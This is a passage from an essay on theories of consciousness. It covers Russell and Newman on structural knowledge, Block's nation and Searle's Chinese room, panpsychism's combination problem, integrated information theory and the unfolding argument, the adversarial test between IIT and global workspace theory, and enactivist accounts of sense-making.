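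The argument depends on what counts as structural. The central premise of Chalmers's version, the structure-and-dynamics argument, is that nobody can deduce a truth about consciousness from purely structural truths by reasoning alone, as Roelofs explains in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*. Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but he also defines spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers object that these definitions make the premise trivially false, because they make experience part of what spatial words mean. Roelofs replies that a small change to the premise, which is not ad hoc, avoids this problem.

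Frank Jackson's story about Mary supports the claim that experience acquaints people with more than relations. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Some functionalists answer that she gains at most an ability. Other materialists accept that she gains a new way of thinking about experience, but deny that it must concern a new property. *Experiences Don't Sum* (Goff 2006) explains that, on this view, experience could turn out to be a physical or functional property even though people have two separate concepts of it. Putnam's example of temperature illustrates the same point.

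So the argument works only if acquaintance reveals what experience *is*. If acquaintance only lets people pick out their experience, they could be picking out a functional state without realising it.

### Newman's objection

Max Newman was a Cambridge mathematician who had helped Russell with two chapters of the book. He agreed that beliefs about the unperceived world have something to do with structure. But he showed that if people knew only that world's structure, they would know almost nothing about it.

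Newman began by defining sameness of structure. Two systems, each with its own relation, have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of those who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though it contains only dots and lines.

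Now take a toy theory of pain on which injury leads to pain, pain leads to wincing, and nothing else leads to anything:

injury → pain → wincing

A purely structural description has to drop the words, including "leads to". What remains is that there are three things and some relation R, which links the first thing to the second and the second to the third, and links no other pairs. A salt cellar, a spoon and the moon fit this description. Let R hold from x to y whenever

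(x is the salt cellar and y is the spoon) or (x is the spoon and y is the moon)

Three objects make nine ordered pairs, counting each object's pairing with itself. A two-place relation either holds or doesn't hold for each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and we can define a relation for every one of them. So anyone who claims that three things have one of these structures under *some* relation is claiming only that there are three of them.

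An obvious objection is that R isn't a real relation but what Newman called a "fictitious" one, whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Newman replied with an example of four events. Suppose someone knows one structure that the events have, and uses it to name them a, α, β and γ. She then wants a real relation that links a to each of the other three, but doesn't link those three to one another. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is trivial but not fictitious. Russell could insist that the world's structure comes from an important relation, but he had no way to compare the importance of relations if he knew only which things they link.

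Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his own statements had been "either false or trivial". Grattan-Guinness (2012) prints the letter in *Logic, Topology and Physics*. Russell explains there that he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events are continuous in space and time, so he had never really meant that people know only structure. Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a "not" is missing from the text of the letter, and that this affects how we should read Russell's view of the challenge, but Newman's proof holds whether or not the word is missing.

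### What causation adds

Functionalists can answer that they claim injury *causes* pain and pain *causes* wincing, not just that some relation links the three. The salt cellar doesn't cause the spoon. Chalmers's account of implementation requires such causal links. Functionalists like Lewis also keep the ordinary terms for inputs and outputs, so a salt cellar can't stand in for an injury.

Newman had already considered a version of this answer, because he took "causal continuity" to be the relation that gives Russell's world its structure. The phrase adds nothing if it only names whatever relation has the right pattern. But if people know directly what it is for one event to be causally next to another, they know something that isn't structural. Newman thought Russell had to accept that people have this direct knowledge. He added that this exception raises the question of why people shouldn't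 know other non-structural properties directly too.

Critics of functionalism can use the same dilemma. They are right that the formalism doesn't describe causation. In the automaton's rule (S, I) → (S′, O′), the arrow only pairs one set of labels with another, as a timetable pairs trains with platforms. Causation comes in only when Chalmers explains what it takes for a physical system to follow the rule.

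This objection is a problem for anyone who thinks a mind is a purely abstract pattern. It is much weaker against computational functionalism, which is about physical systems that implement computations. A biochemist's account of digestion also relies on causes without explaining what causation is in itself, and nobody concludes that it leaves out digestion. Critics will reply that experience is different because people are acquainted with it from within. But their argument then depends on acquaintance again, and the point about causation adds little.

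This leaves open what causation is. Russell defined it, in its broadest sense, as covering all laws that connect events at different times. If laws are just patterns, functionalists need a way to tell genuine laws from arbitrary patterns like the one involving the salt cellar. If causation is a power that things have, then a description of patterns leaves something out, and critics can propose that this power is related to experience. Integrated information theory, for example, bases its account of consciousness on a system's causal power over itself.

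### Keeping the pattern and changing the parts

Two thought experiments lead to a similar objection without any theory of relations. Both keep the pattern of a mind but change what carries it out.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagined giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio that connects them to one another and to an artificial body. Each person follows one simple rule, such as pressing a certain button if a certain light comes on while the system is in state G. Satellites display the current state to everyone. For an hour or so, the nation runs the program of a human mind. Block thought it very doubtful that the nation as a whole would feel anything if someone burned the artificial body's hand.

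Putnam stipulated that a creature that feels pain cannot have parts that feel pain. This ruled out swarms of bees, and it also rules out the nation. Block found the restriction arbitrary. He imagined tiny intelligent aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. If a traveller to their part of the universe gradually had her matter replaced by these ships, she would surely go on feeling pain, even though her parts would contain minds.

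Functionalists can also question whether the nation has the right organisation. If everyone reads a single state from the satellites, the parts of the system may interact much less than the parts of a brain do, and Chalmers's version of functionalism would not count the system as a copy of a brain. If each person instead played the part of one neuron, Chalmers would expect the system to have experiences, for the same reasons he gives about silicon chips. Block's case would then provide only an intuition that it wouldn't have them.

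It's hard to know how much to trust that intuition. Leibniz had a similar one about a machine that can think and feel. If it were as big as a mill, a visitor would see only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't find a perception either, and Chalmers makes much the same point about neurons.

John Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out other characters as the book instructs. His answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Since he does everything a computer would do if the rulebook were its program, Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In his terms,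 syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. He later went further and argued that physical processes have no syntax of their own.

A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, although the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that does understand it. Searle's own failure to understand doesn't rule out a second system that does, though this defence may sound like an excuse.

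The computer scientist William Rapaport rejects Searle's conclusion more directly. In "Semantics as Syntax", published in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), he defines syntax as the properties of a set of marks and the relations among them. Semantics concerns the relations between the marks and a second set, the things they mean. Rapaport then combines the two sets into one. The relations between marks and their meanings now hold within that combined set, so by his definition they are part of its syntax.

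Rapaport illustrates this with a hamburger. When a person sees one, some of her neurons fire in a way that represents it, and others represent the word "hamburger". He thinks her understanding lies in relations within this one system of neural firings, and that a computer's internal states could be related in the same way. The hamburger itself never has to enter the system. He accepts that people can explain one set of marks using another, but points out that such explanations must end somewhere. At that point, he says, people understand a set of marks simply by getting used to working with it.

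Rapaport and Searle disagree partly because they use the word "syntax" differently. Rapaport defines it so that both a brain and the world have a syntax. Searle meant formal symbols that a program sorts by their shape, so he could agree that relations among a perceiving animal's neurons are enough for understanding and still deny that a program is enough. Rapaport does show that a system need not contain the things its words mean. But Newman's problem arises again inside the combined set, because many relations pair words with images, and something has to make one of them the relation of meaning. A functionalist can appeal to causes here too, since the image of a hamburger and the word "hamburger" tend to activate each other, which singles out one pairing.

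Understanding a word is also different from having an experience that is present to someone. Rapaport (2022) discusses felt qualities separately in *A Role for Qualia*. The possibility of inverted qualia suggests that a colour's role doesn't determine its felt quality. Rapaport compares this to arithmetic, whose axioms don't determine what the number three is. Various sets can play the role of three, and he suggests that a physical implementation can similarly play the role of red.

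This gives functionalists something to fill the role, and Rapaport thinks it need not be biological. But the comparison with arithmetic is limited, because arithmetic is the same whichever set plays the role of three, while a patient cares very much whether the state that plays the role of pain actually hurts.

### Experience as what has the structure

Russellian monists accept that physics describes only the structure of matter, and propose that experience is connected to whatever has that structure. In one version, matter's intrinsic nature gives rise to experience under the right conditions but isn't itself experience. Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter involve experience, though perhaps of a very simple kind. Goff lists Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington as forerunners of this approach. It appeals because it would give matter an intrinsic nature and experience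 a place in the physical world.

Galen Strawson argues for panpsychism from the idea that emergence must be intelligible. Liquidity emerges from molecules that aren't liquid, but someone who understood the molecules could see why. Strawson thinks nobody, not even God, could see why experience would arise from wholly non-experiential matter. If that could happen, he says, anything could come from anything, including something from nothing. He concludes that the ultimate constituents of the physical world ("ultimates") must involve experience.

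Goff replies that panpsychism has the same problem, because it doesn't explain how small experiences combine into a large one. This is known as the combination problem. William James described it by imagining a hundred feelings packed together as closely as possible. Each remains the feeling it was, unaware of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a 101st feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the first hundred. In Goff's version, a billion ultimates (the basic constituents of matter) in a brain each feel slightly pained. This makes it no clearer why there should be a further subject who is in pain than if the ultimates felt nothing.

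Goff also argues that the combination is contradictory, even if subjects could join together. Suppose ten slightly pained ultimates make up one severely pained thing, Big Pain, whose experience consists entirely of theirs. An experience just is how it feels, so each slight pain could be part of Big Pain's experience only if feeling slightly pained were part of how Big Pain feels. But Big Pain feels severe pain, which none of the ten feels.

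A panpsychist might answer that ten slight pains could add up to a severe one, as ten quiet voices make a loud sound. But the sound is loud to a listener who hears all the voices together, and the ten ultimates have no such listener.

Strawson admits that he can't explain how experiences combine. He says that human experience need not resemble the experience of a fundamental physical entity, any more than a brain resembles an electron, and that the way one arises from the other need be no more mysterious than the way liquidity arises from molecules. Goff considers this a statement of faith, much like physicalists' trust that experience somehow emerges from matter that has none.

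Goff's criticism also bears on the original argument against functionalism. Strawson needs introspection to reveal what experience really is, because otherwise experience might turn out to be a functional property. But if introspection reveals this much, people should be able to tell whether their experience consists of billions of smaller experiences, and it doesn't seem to. If panpsychists answer that introspection can miss such facts, functionalists can say that it also misses the fact that experience is functional.

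One way to avoid having to merge a billion subjects into one is to suppose that ultimates have qualities such as painfulness without being subjects who feel them, and that these qualities blend in a brain like paints on a canvas. But it is hard to make sense of a pain that nobody feels, and the proposal would still have to explain how blended qualities come to be present to someone.

Panpsychists also need to say which collections of ultimates form subjects. Block's nation consists of a billion conscious people, yet most readers doubt that the nation itself is a subject. So attributing experience to the parts doesn't settle whether the whole has any. An electron in a chip presumably has the same intrinsic nature as an electron in a neuron, so panpsychists who think that brains are conscious and chips aren't must explain the difference by how the parts are arranged.

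## Participation as a system's causal power over itself

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi and other neuroscientists have developed, is the most exact account of how a system's parts might have to be arranged for it to be conscious. Its proponents hold that the parts of a conscious system must affect one another so that the whole has causal power over itself, and that turning inputs into the right outputs is not enough. This lets theorists define being affected and acting from within as properties of a system and, for very small systems, calculate them.

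### From experience to causes

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from experience instead of behaviour or brain activity. They take the existence of experience as certain, then list five properties, called axioms, that they think every conceivable experience has. Their example is a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees her bed, her body and a white wall. For each axiom, they propose a matching property that the physical basis of experience must have.

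| Axiom | Her experience | What its physical basis must have |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for her | Causal power over itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | One specific cause and effect |
| Integration | It is one whole, with no separate left and right halves | Power that belongs to the units together and not to separate groups of them |
| Exclusion | It takes in this scene, no less and no more | A definite set of units |
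| Composition | It has parts and relations, such as a body on a bed | Subsets of units with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

The first row is close to what "subjective presence" means here. The list leaves out mood, will, a sense of self and the feeling of being a subject who faces an object. Albantakis and colleagues argue that people can conceive of experiences that lack these features, and can have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. So a system can participate, in IIT's sense, without a body to look after or anything at stake.

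The step from the second column to the third is an inference to a good explanation, not a proof, so someone can accept that her experience is unified and still doubt that its physical basis must be unified in the sense the theory defines.

"Cause–effect power" means that a thing can be affected and can produce effects. To measure it, a theorist imagines setting a system's units to every possible combination of states and recording how probable each next state is. The resulting table is like the automaton tables for the limb, except that it covers every physical unit and gives probabilities. In the preprint of the same paper, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) add that intrinsic physical properties and laws of nature have no role beyond what the table records.

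IIT therefore only partly supports the critics of structural descriptions. Unlike Russellian monists, its proponents think a complete description of causes and effects would omit nothing, because they identify an experience with a certain cause-effect structure. But the physical units themselves must have that structure, and another system with the same outputs may lack it. Using an algorithm to calculate the structure also does not imply that consciousness is an algorithm. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) warns against this confusion and describes the theory as non-computational.

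### Cutting a pair of units

Integration is easiest to see in two on/off units, A and B, that copy each other's previous state at every step. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on.

Now cut the connection from A to B by replacing its signal with a coin flip. A will still be off at the next step, but B could be either on or off, so the probability of the original next state falls from 1 to ½. The information lost is

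p × log₂(p ÷ p_cut) = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

where p is the probability of that next state in the intact pair and p_cut is its probability after the cut. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses one bit.

In a one-way chain, by contrast, A follows a sensor outside the pair and B copies A. The theory treats everything outside the pair as fixed, so A's next state is certain. Replacing A's influence on B with noise loses one bit, as before, but doing the same in the other direction changes nothing because B never affected A.

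| Pair | Influence replaced by noise | Probability of the next state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | A on B | 1 → ½ | 1 bit |
| Loop | B on A | 1 → ½ | 1 bit |
| Chain | A on B | 1 → ½ | 1 bit |
| Chain | B on A | 1 → 1 | 0 bits |

A system's integration depends on its weakest division, following the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". The chain and the original withdrawal circuit therefore both have zero integration.

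This example is simplified. The full measure, φ, also runs the calculation backwards, from the present state to its causes, and takes the smaller result. It compares the loss from each cut with the most that such a cut could lose, and has a rule for ties, so its value for the loop need not be one bit. The chain's value is still zero, because φ is zero for any system in which at least one unit cannot reach another.

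### Which units form a subject

Many overlapping groups of units can be integrated to some degree. By the exclusion postulate, only the group with the highest φ counts as a conscious whole, and any overlapping group with less does not. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, three units together have a φ of 0.13, two of them have 0.17, and one of those two has 0.06 by itself. The pair wins, and the third unit is only part of its surroundings. (The same rule is meant to settle the grain at which to describe a system.)

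Integrated information theory's exclusion postulate gives a rule for which collections form subjects, which panpsychists lacked. It also gives a reason for Putnam's ban on conscious systems with conscious parts, which Block found arbitrary. Under the postulate, Block's nation could be conscious only if its φ exceeded that of every group of neurons inside it, and then none of its citizens would be conscious.

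The rule implies that some tiny physical changes alter which subjects exist. Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit network that forms a single conscious whole. In a slightly modified version, four of the units are a little more integrated than all six, so those four form a subject without the other two. Chalmers found abrupt changes of this kind implausible in his replacement cases, but a defender of IIT has to accept that some occur.

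A quantity separate from φ, written Φ, is meant to measure how much experience a system has. After finding the winning group, the theorist works out the causes and effects that each of its subsets specifies, and how these overlap. The resulting structure is meant to correspond to what the experience is like, and Φ is a total taken over that structure. A ring of six units, each copying the one before, has a φ of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65. The six-unit network, whose varied connections form a lattice, has a Φ of 6,747. Albantakis and colleagues think that parts of the cortex at the back of the brain resemble the lattice. The cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cortex but consists of many nearly separate modules, and they use this to explain why it seems to contribute nothing to experience.

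A unit can contribute to the structure even while it is off. In a five-unit example, switching one unit off raised Φ slightly from 10.79. Fixing the same unit permanently off cut Φ to 3.31, because the unit could no longer make a difference. Someone watching only that unit at that moment could not tell the two networks apart. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a nearly silent cortex could support experience if its neurons were able to fire, but not if they were disabled.

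### Three coin counters

Functionalists also care about what would have happened under other inputs, so it isn't obvious how far they and IIT's proponents disagree. Albantakis and colleagues designed three small circuits that help locate the disagreement. Each could run a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight coins. All three have the same inputs and outputs. Each has three on/off units and cycles through eight overall states, moving one step for every coin. As finite-state automata with a single label for each state, they are identical.

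The three circuits differ in how their units affect one another. Two are integrated wholes with the same φ, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. In the third, signals run from one unit to the other two and never back, so its φ is zero and it splits into two lesser systems.

So if IIT is right, the third circuit is a counterexample to functionalism about single-label automata like Putnam's. It isn't a counterexample to Chalmers's principle, because the three circuits have different organisations on his stricter account of implementation. Much of what IIT requires is therefore causal organisation that Chalmers's functionalism could include. IIT doesn't require neurons for consciousness, but its proponents still deny experience to an ordinary digital computer that simulates a conscious network, because of how the computer's own parts interact.

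### Unfolding a toggle

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attack on IIT as science. It starts from the fact that every network with feedback can be matched by one without it, and a toggle switch illustrates how.

Each press of the toggle changes its state, from off to on or from on to off. In Boolean terms, with *x* as 1 for a press and 0 for no press:

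next state = present state XOR *x*

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The gate can toggle indefinitely if its output feeds back as an input, so that its present state helps to cause its next one.

To remove the feedback for three steps, an engineer can build three gates in a row. The toggle starts at 0, so:

s₁ = 0 XOR x₁

s₂ = s₁ XOR x₂

s₃ = s₂ XOR x₃

Both devices give the states 1, 1, 0 for the inputs 1, 0, 1, and they also agree on the other seven possible input sequences. But no gate in the row affects itself or an earlier gate, so the row has no integration. The row also stops working after the third step, and a fourth step would require a fourth gate.

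The same method works on any network that updates in steps, but it needs one copy of the network for each update. If a brain-like network updated a thousand times a second, matching an hour of conversation would take 3.6 million copies.

IIT's proponents had accepted this possibility years earlier. *Consciousness* (2014) describes a feed-forward system that matches a human brain's behaviour for a limited time. It would pass the Turing test, have zero Φ and be a "perfect" zombie. Doerig and colleagues argue that this concession takes IIT out of science. Their reasoning is as follows:

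1. The science of consciousness depends on subjective reports, or on measurements that researchers have found to go with them.
2. Any network with feedback has a feed-forward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse also holds.
3. Systems with the same inputs and outputs give the same reports in every experiment.
4. Researchers can't use brain activity as an independent sign of consciousness, because how brain activity relates to consciousness is what they want to find out.

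Suppose a study finds high φ in people who report seeing a face and low φ in people who don't. A feed-forward system could produce all the same reports with zero φ, and another system could produce a sleeper's reports, or no reports at all, with arbitrarily high φ. If these systems' reports count as evidence, they refute the theory. If proponents answer that the first system is unconscious whatever it reports, their only reason is the theory itself. Doerig and colleagues argue that stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses doesn't solve this problem, because the stimulation is just another input.

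They direct the argument at every theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. Besides IIT, their main example is Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, on which people consciously see something when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) likewise describes the underlying problem as being that the process that supposedly generates consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

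### What the twins do and don't settle

Researchers can find out whether a system has feedback if they look inside it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared a four-unit network with feedback and a φ of 0.28 bits to a one-way chain whose φ is zero. The two systems behave identically when an experimenter only sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay. But recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

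The feedback is an ordinary physical fact, but the recordings can't show whether losing it would make any difference to experience. Doerig and colleagues call this part of the theory untestable.

Some feed-forward systems are no larger than the feedback systems they match. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) considers feed-forward systems with exactly as many states as their counterparts and the same transitions among them. A theorist can't dismiss these systems, as one might dismiss unfolded brains, by replying that they are too large for anyone ever to build and so nobody will ever have to explain their reports. Nor can the theorist say that feedback matters in these pairs because it saves parts.

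*Time consciousness* proposes that the dispute comes from treating time as a series of separate moments, with an input at one and an output at another. A brain, unlike the toggle, changes continuously, but the argument only needs a twin whose reports match as closely as anyone can measure. The reply would have to show that continuous time affects the reports, or give a separate reason to think it matters to experience.

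A more promising reply, made in *When philosophical nuance matters*, is that the unfolding argument defines function too coarsely. IIT and recurrent processing theory both allow that different materials could support consciousness if they have the right abstract network structure, which is much like what many functionalists believe. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that other researchers already consider recurrent processing theory compatible with computational functionalism, if the theory requires feedback in the algorithm and not in the physical causes.

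Functionalists have their own reasons to resist the argument. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) revise their earlier proposal, which defined a system's functional states by how it would respond to every possible future sequence of inputs. Under that definition, a network with feedback, its unfolded version and a complete lookup table all have the same functional structure. Kanai and Ma came to regard this as a defect, so their new definition also includes how the system's internal parts respond to interventions.

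Anyone who denies that Blockhead has a mind needs something like this revision, and then faces the same question as IIT's proponents, since no report from Blockhead could show that it lacks experience. If the unfolding argument makes IIT unscientific, it does the same to mainstream functionalism, and only behaviourists and input-output functionalists avoid the objection. Even they can't cite an experiment showing that the feed-forward twin *is* conscious, because its reports would be the same if it weren't.

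Proponents of IIT can still defend it by its explanatory virtues. Albantakis and colleagues want to test the theory on human experience and then extrapolate to other systems, judging it by its scope, simplicity and coherence as well as its predictions. Scientists often extrapolate to cases they can't check. But a functional theory could fit the same human data and disagree with IIT only about the twins, so the choice between the two would depend entirely on explanatory virtues.

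In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that IIT separates experience so completely from anything measurable that people could no longer trust reports of first-person experience. Since IIT's axioms rest on such reports, accepting the theory would undermine those axioms.

This objection only partly succeeds. On IIT, the neural structure that constitutes a person's experience can also help produce what she says about it, and this remains true even if a zombie says the same things. She may also answer that she knows her experience is unified because she has it, not because she hears her own reports. But her zombie twin would give the same answer, so other people can't treat her answer as evidence for the axioms.

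### A test in human brains

The largest direct test of IIT so far compared it with global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information across widely connected networks, especially in the prefrontal cortex. The theory is about what the brain does with information, and systems with different wiring could do the same.

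The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Proponents of both theories helped design the study and agreed in advance what would count as a failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

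The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 with functional MRI, recorded the magnetic fields of 102 people's brains (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, shown at different orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They had to watch for a few specified targets, but most of the images were not targets, which let the researchers separate seeing an image from responding to it.

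| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Mainly in the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it goes |
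| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas and areas selective for faces or objects, throughout | Those selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

On the first question, Ferrante and colleagues could tell whether someone was seeing a face or an object from activity at either the back or the front of the cortex. They could also use activity at the back to tell which way a face was pointing, but could hardly do so with activity at the front. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back never improved the results. IIT's proponents had predicted this, although both sides had agreed that the prediction wasn't critical for IIT.

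IIT also passed the second test, but only by the lenient standard agreed beforehand. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 showed activity that lasted as long as the image. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, though the face was still visible and its orientation presumably still part of the experience. The workspace theory did worse, because although many prefrontal electrodes responded when an image appeared, none of the 655 showed the predicted second response when it disappeared.

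The third test went against both theories on the measure chosen in advance. Early visual areas did not stay synchronised with the selective areas. This was the most serious failure for IIT, whose proponents hold that connections within the network help determine what someone experiences. A second, exploratory measure found brief links with the prefrontal cortex, which was consistent with the workspace theory. The evidence against IIT on this point is not conclusive, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

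The consortium declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, not the mathematical core of either theory. A proponent of IIT could therefore give up the claim that consciousness is located in the back of the cortex and still keep φ.

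Nobody could have tested φ directly in these participants, because even the best electrodes miss nearly every neuron in a human brain. Even for one four-unit network with a single unit unrecorded, He and colleagues proved that any valid 95 per cent interval for φ must be at least 1.02 bits wide on average. The largest φ a four-unit system can have is 1.21 bits.

Suppose, though, that researchers could measure φ perfectly, and that it rose and fell exactly with what people reported. The participants' reports and behaviour would change along with φ, so a functionalist could attribute the difference in experience to the change in function. The study would also not have varied the material, since every participant, awake or asleep, would have a brain made of living neurons. It would show that some change in organisation makes a difference to experience *in neurons*, but Block or Seth could accept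 that and still hold that the same organisation in silicon would feel like nothing.

Research on other animals has the same limitation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice, and Ferrante and colleagues expect animal studies to supply the single-neuron recordings that their own study lacked. To separate organisation from material, researchers would need a system with a brain's causal organisation and no neurons. They would also need evidence about its experience other than its reports, because it would give the same reports whether or not it had any experience.

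## Participation as the sense-making of a living body

Integrated information theory allows a system to participate even when nothing is at stake for it, but enactivists disagree. In their view, being affected means that things can go well or badly for you, and this is true only of something that has to keep itself going. Their movement began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They argued that an organism's structure and history of acting determine which features of its surroundings make a difference to it, and that it doesn't copy a ready-made world into its head.

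Their simplest illustration is Boolean. Bittorio is a simulated ring of on/off cells, each of which takes its next state from its own present state and those of its two neighbours. The ring drifts through a soup of random 0s and 1s, and whatever hits a cell replaces that cell's state. Under one rule, an odd number of hits in a row at the same spot changes Bittorio's pattern and an even number leaves it as it was, although nothing in the soup sets odd sequences apart.

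But nothing is good or bad for Bittorio, because the computer keeps the ring going whatever its pattern. Later enactivists looked to biology to explain how something could matter to a system.

### The bacterium and the sugar

In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson discusses a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. If its receptors detect more sugar than they did a few seconds earlier, it tends to put off the next tumble. Roughly:

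keep swimming = sugar now > sugar a few seconds ago

The bacterium's runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than its runs away from it, so the bacterium gradually drifts up the gradient. A toy with a light sensor could follow the same rule and drift towards a lamp. Enactivists use five linked concepts to explain what the bacterium has that the toy lacks.

Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. In a bacterium, for example, a network of chemical reactions continually rebuilds the molecules that carry out those reactions and builds the membrane that holds them together. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars but not itself.

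Autonomy is the same circular arrangement without the restriction to chemistry. Each process in an autonomous network depends on at least one other in the network and helps make at least one other possible. For example, the bacterium's reactions and its membrane depend on each other. Varela thought that nervous and immune systems are also autonomous in this sense.

Precariousness means that these processes would run down without one another's support. A stone can last a million years without any activity, but a bacterium's proteins break down and its membrane leaks, so an active cell soon falls apart without fuel.

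Di Paolo argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that self-production alone distinguishes only between an organism's being alive and being dead. A cell might survive a disturbance just by being sturdy, and then no condition it could survive would be worse for it than any other. He therefore added adaptivity. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands quote a later version of the definition, on which an adaptive system responds when its own states are heading towards the limit of what it can survive, changing how it interacts with its surroundings so as to avoid that limit. A candle flame, an example the philosopher Mark Bickhard uses, melts the wax that feeds it but does nothing differently when the wax is running low, whereas a sugar-seeking bacterium changes direction more often when sugar gets scarcer.

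Sense-making is adaptivity from the organism's side. Sugar molecules would have the same structure if there were no life, but they are food only in relation to a metabolism that can use them and could fail without them. Enactivists hold that this relation, unlike a coin's being "heads", doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation, so sugar would be good for a bacterium even if no biologist had ever looked at one.

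The swimming and the metabolism are less tightly connected than the example suggests. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolise, because its receptors respond to the molecules themselves and not to the energy they provide, though Seth cites research suggesting that in some cases swimming and metabolism can't be separated. An enactivist can say that swimming towards a useless chemical is a mistake because it does nothing for the cell's survival. This is a good answer, but someone could also explain the mistake by appealing to evolution, since the receptors presumably evolved because the chemicals they detect usually led to food. That explanation doesn't require anything to matter to this particular bacterium.

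### Whether the bacterium evaluates anything

Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues raise a further problem. If the bacterium evaluates its situation, something inside it must do the evaluating, perhaps a change in its structure. If that change must itself be evaluated, the evaluations never end. If it doesn't, and a blind mechanism is enough, it is unclear why anyone should speak of a mind.

The regress stops almost immediately in the bacterium. Small chemical groups slowly attach to its receptors and detach, so their number reflects how much sugar there was a few seconds ago. The receptors' activity depends on this number and on the current sugar level, and it changes how often the cell tumbles without anything else having to read the result. But this solves only half of the enactivist's problem, because an engineer could still describe the whole process as an automaton with a short memory.

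Some theorists close to enactivism accept that there is only a mechanism. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, think evolution has made simple organisms respond to certain features of the world without those features having to mean anything to them. Mario Villalobos and others go back to Maturana and Varela's earliest work and reject even the idea that the bacterium has a goal. They compare its apparent purpose to the sun's apparent movement around the earth. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues observe that neither position explains how experience arises later, in animals that clearly have it.

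### Sense-making between people

*Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), by Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo, extends the theory to social life. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they step to the same side, and then both step back. They keep blocking each other for a few seconds, though both want to stop. De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that an interaction like this can become autonomous, in that each person's movements prompt the other's and keep the encounter going. The two people must also remain autonomous. If one picked the other up and moved her, the interaction would no longer be social.

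In participatory sense-making, people affect how they each make sense of things by coordinating with one another. Together they can arrive at meanings they would not have reached alone, as when a parent and baby make up a game as they go along. The theory opposes the view that people understand each other mainly by inferring hidden mental states from observation. It has inspired experiments on perceptual crossing, in which two people try to find each other by touch in a simple virtual space.

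If De Jaegher and Di Paolo are right, a description of one person's internal organisation leaves out part of how she understands others. Functionalists can accept this and describe both people together, as two automata whose outputs are each other's inputs. The theory also adds little to an account of the person carrying the hot dish, whose hand would hurt just as much if she were alone.

### Two biological views

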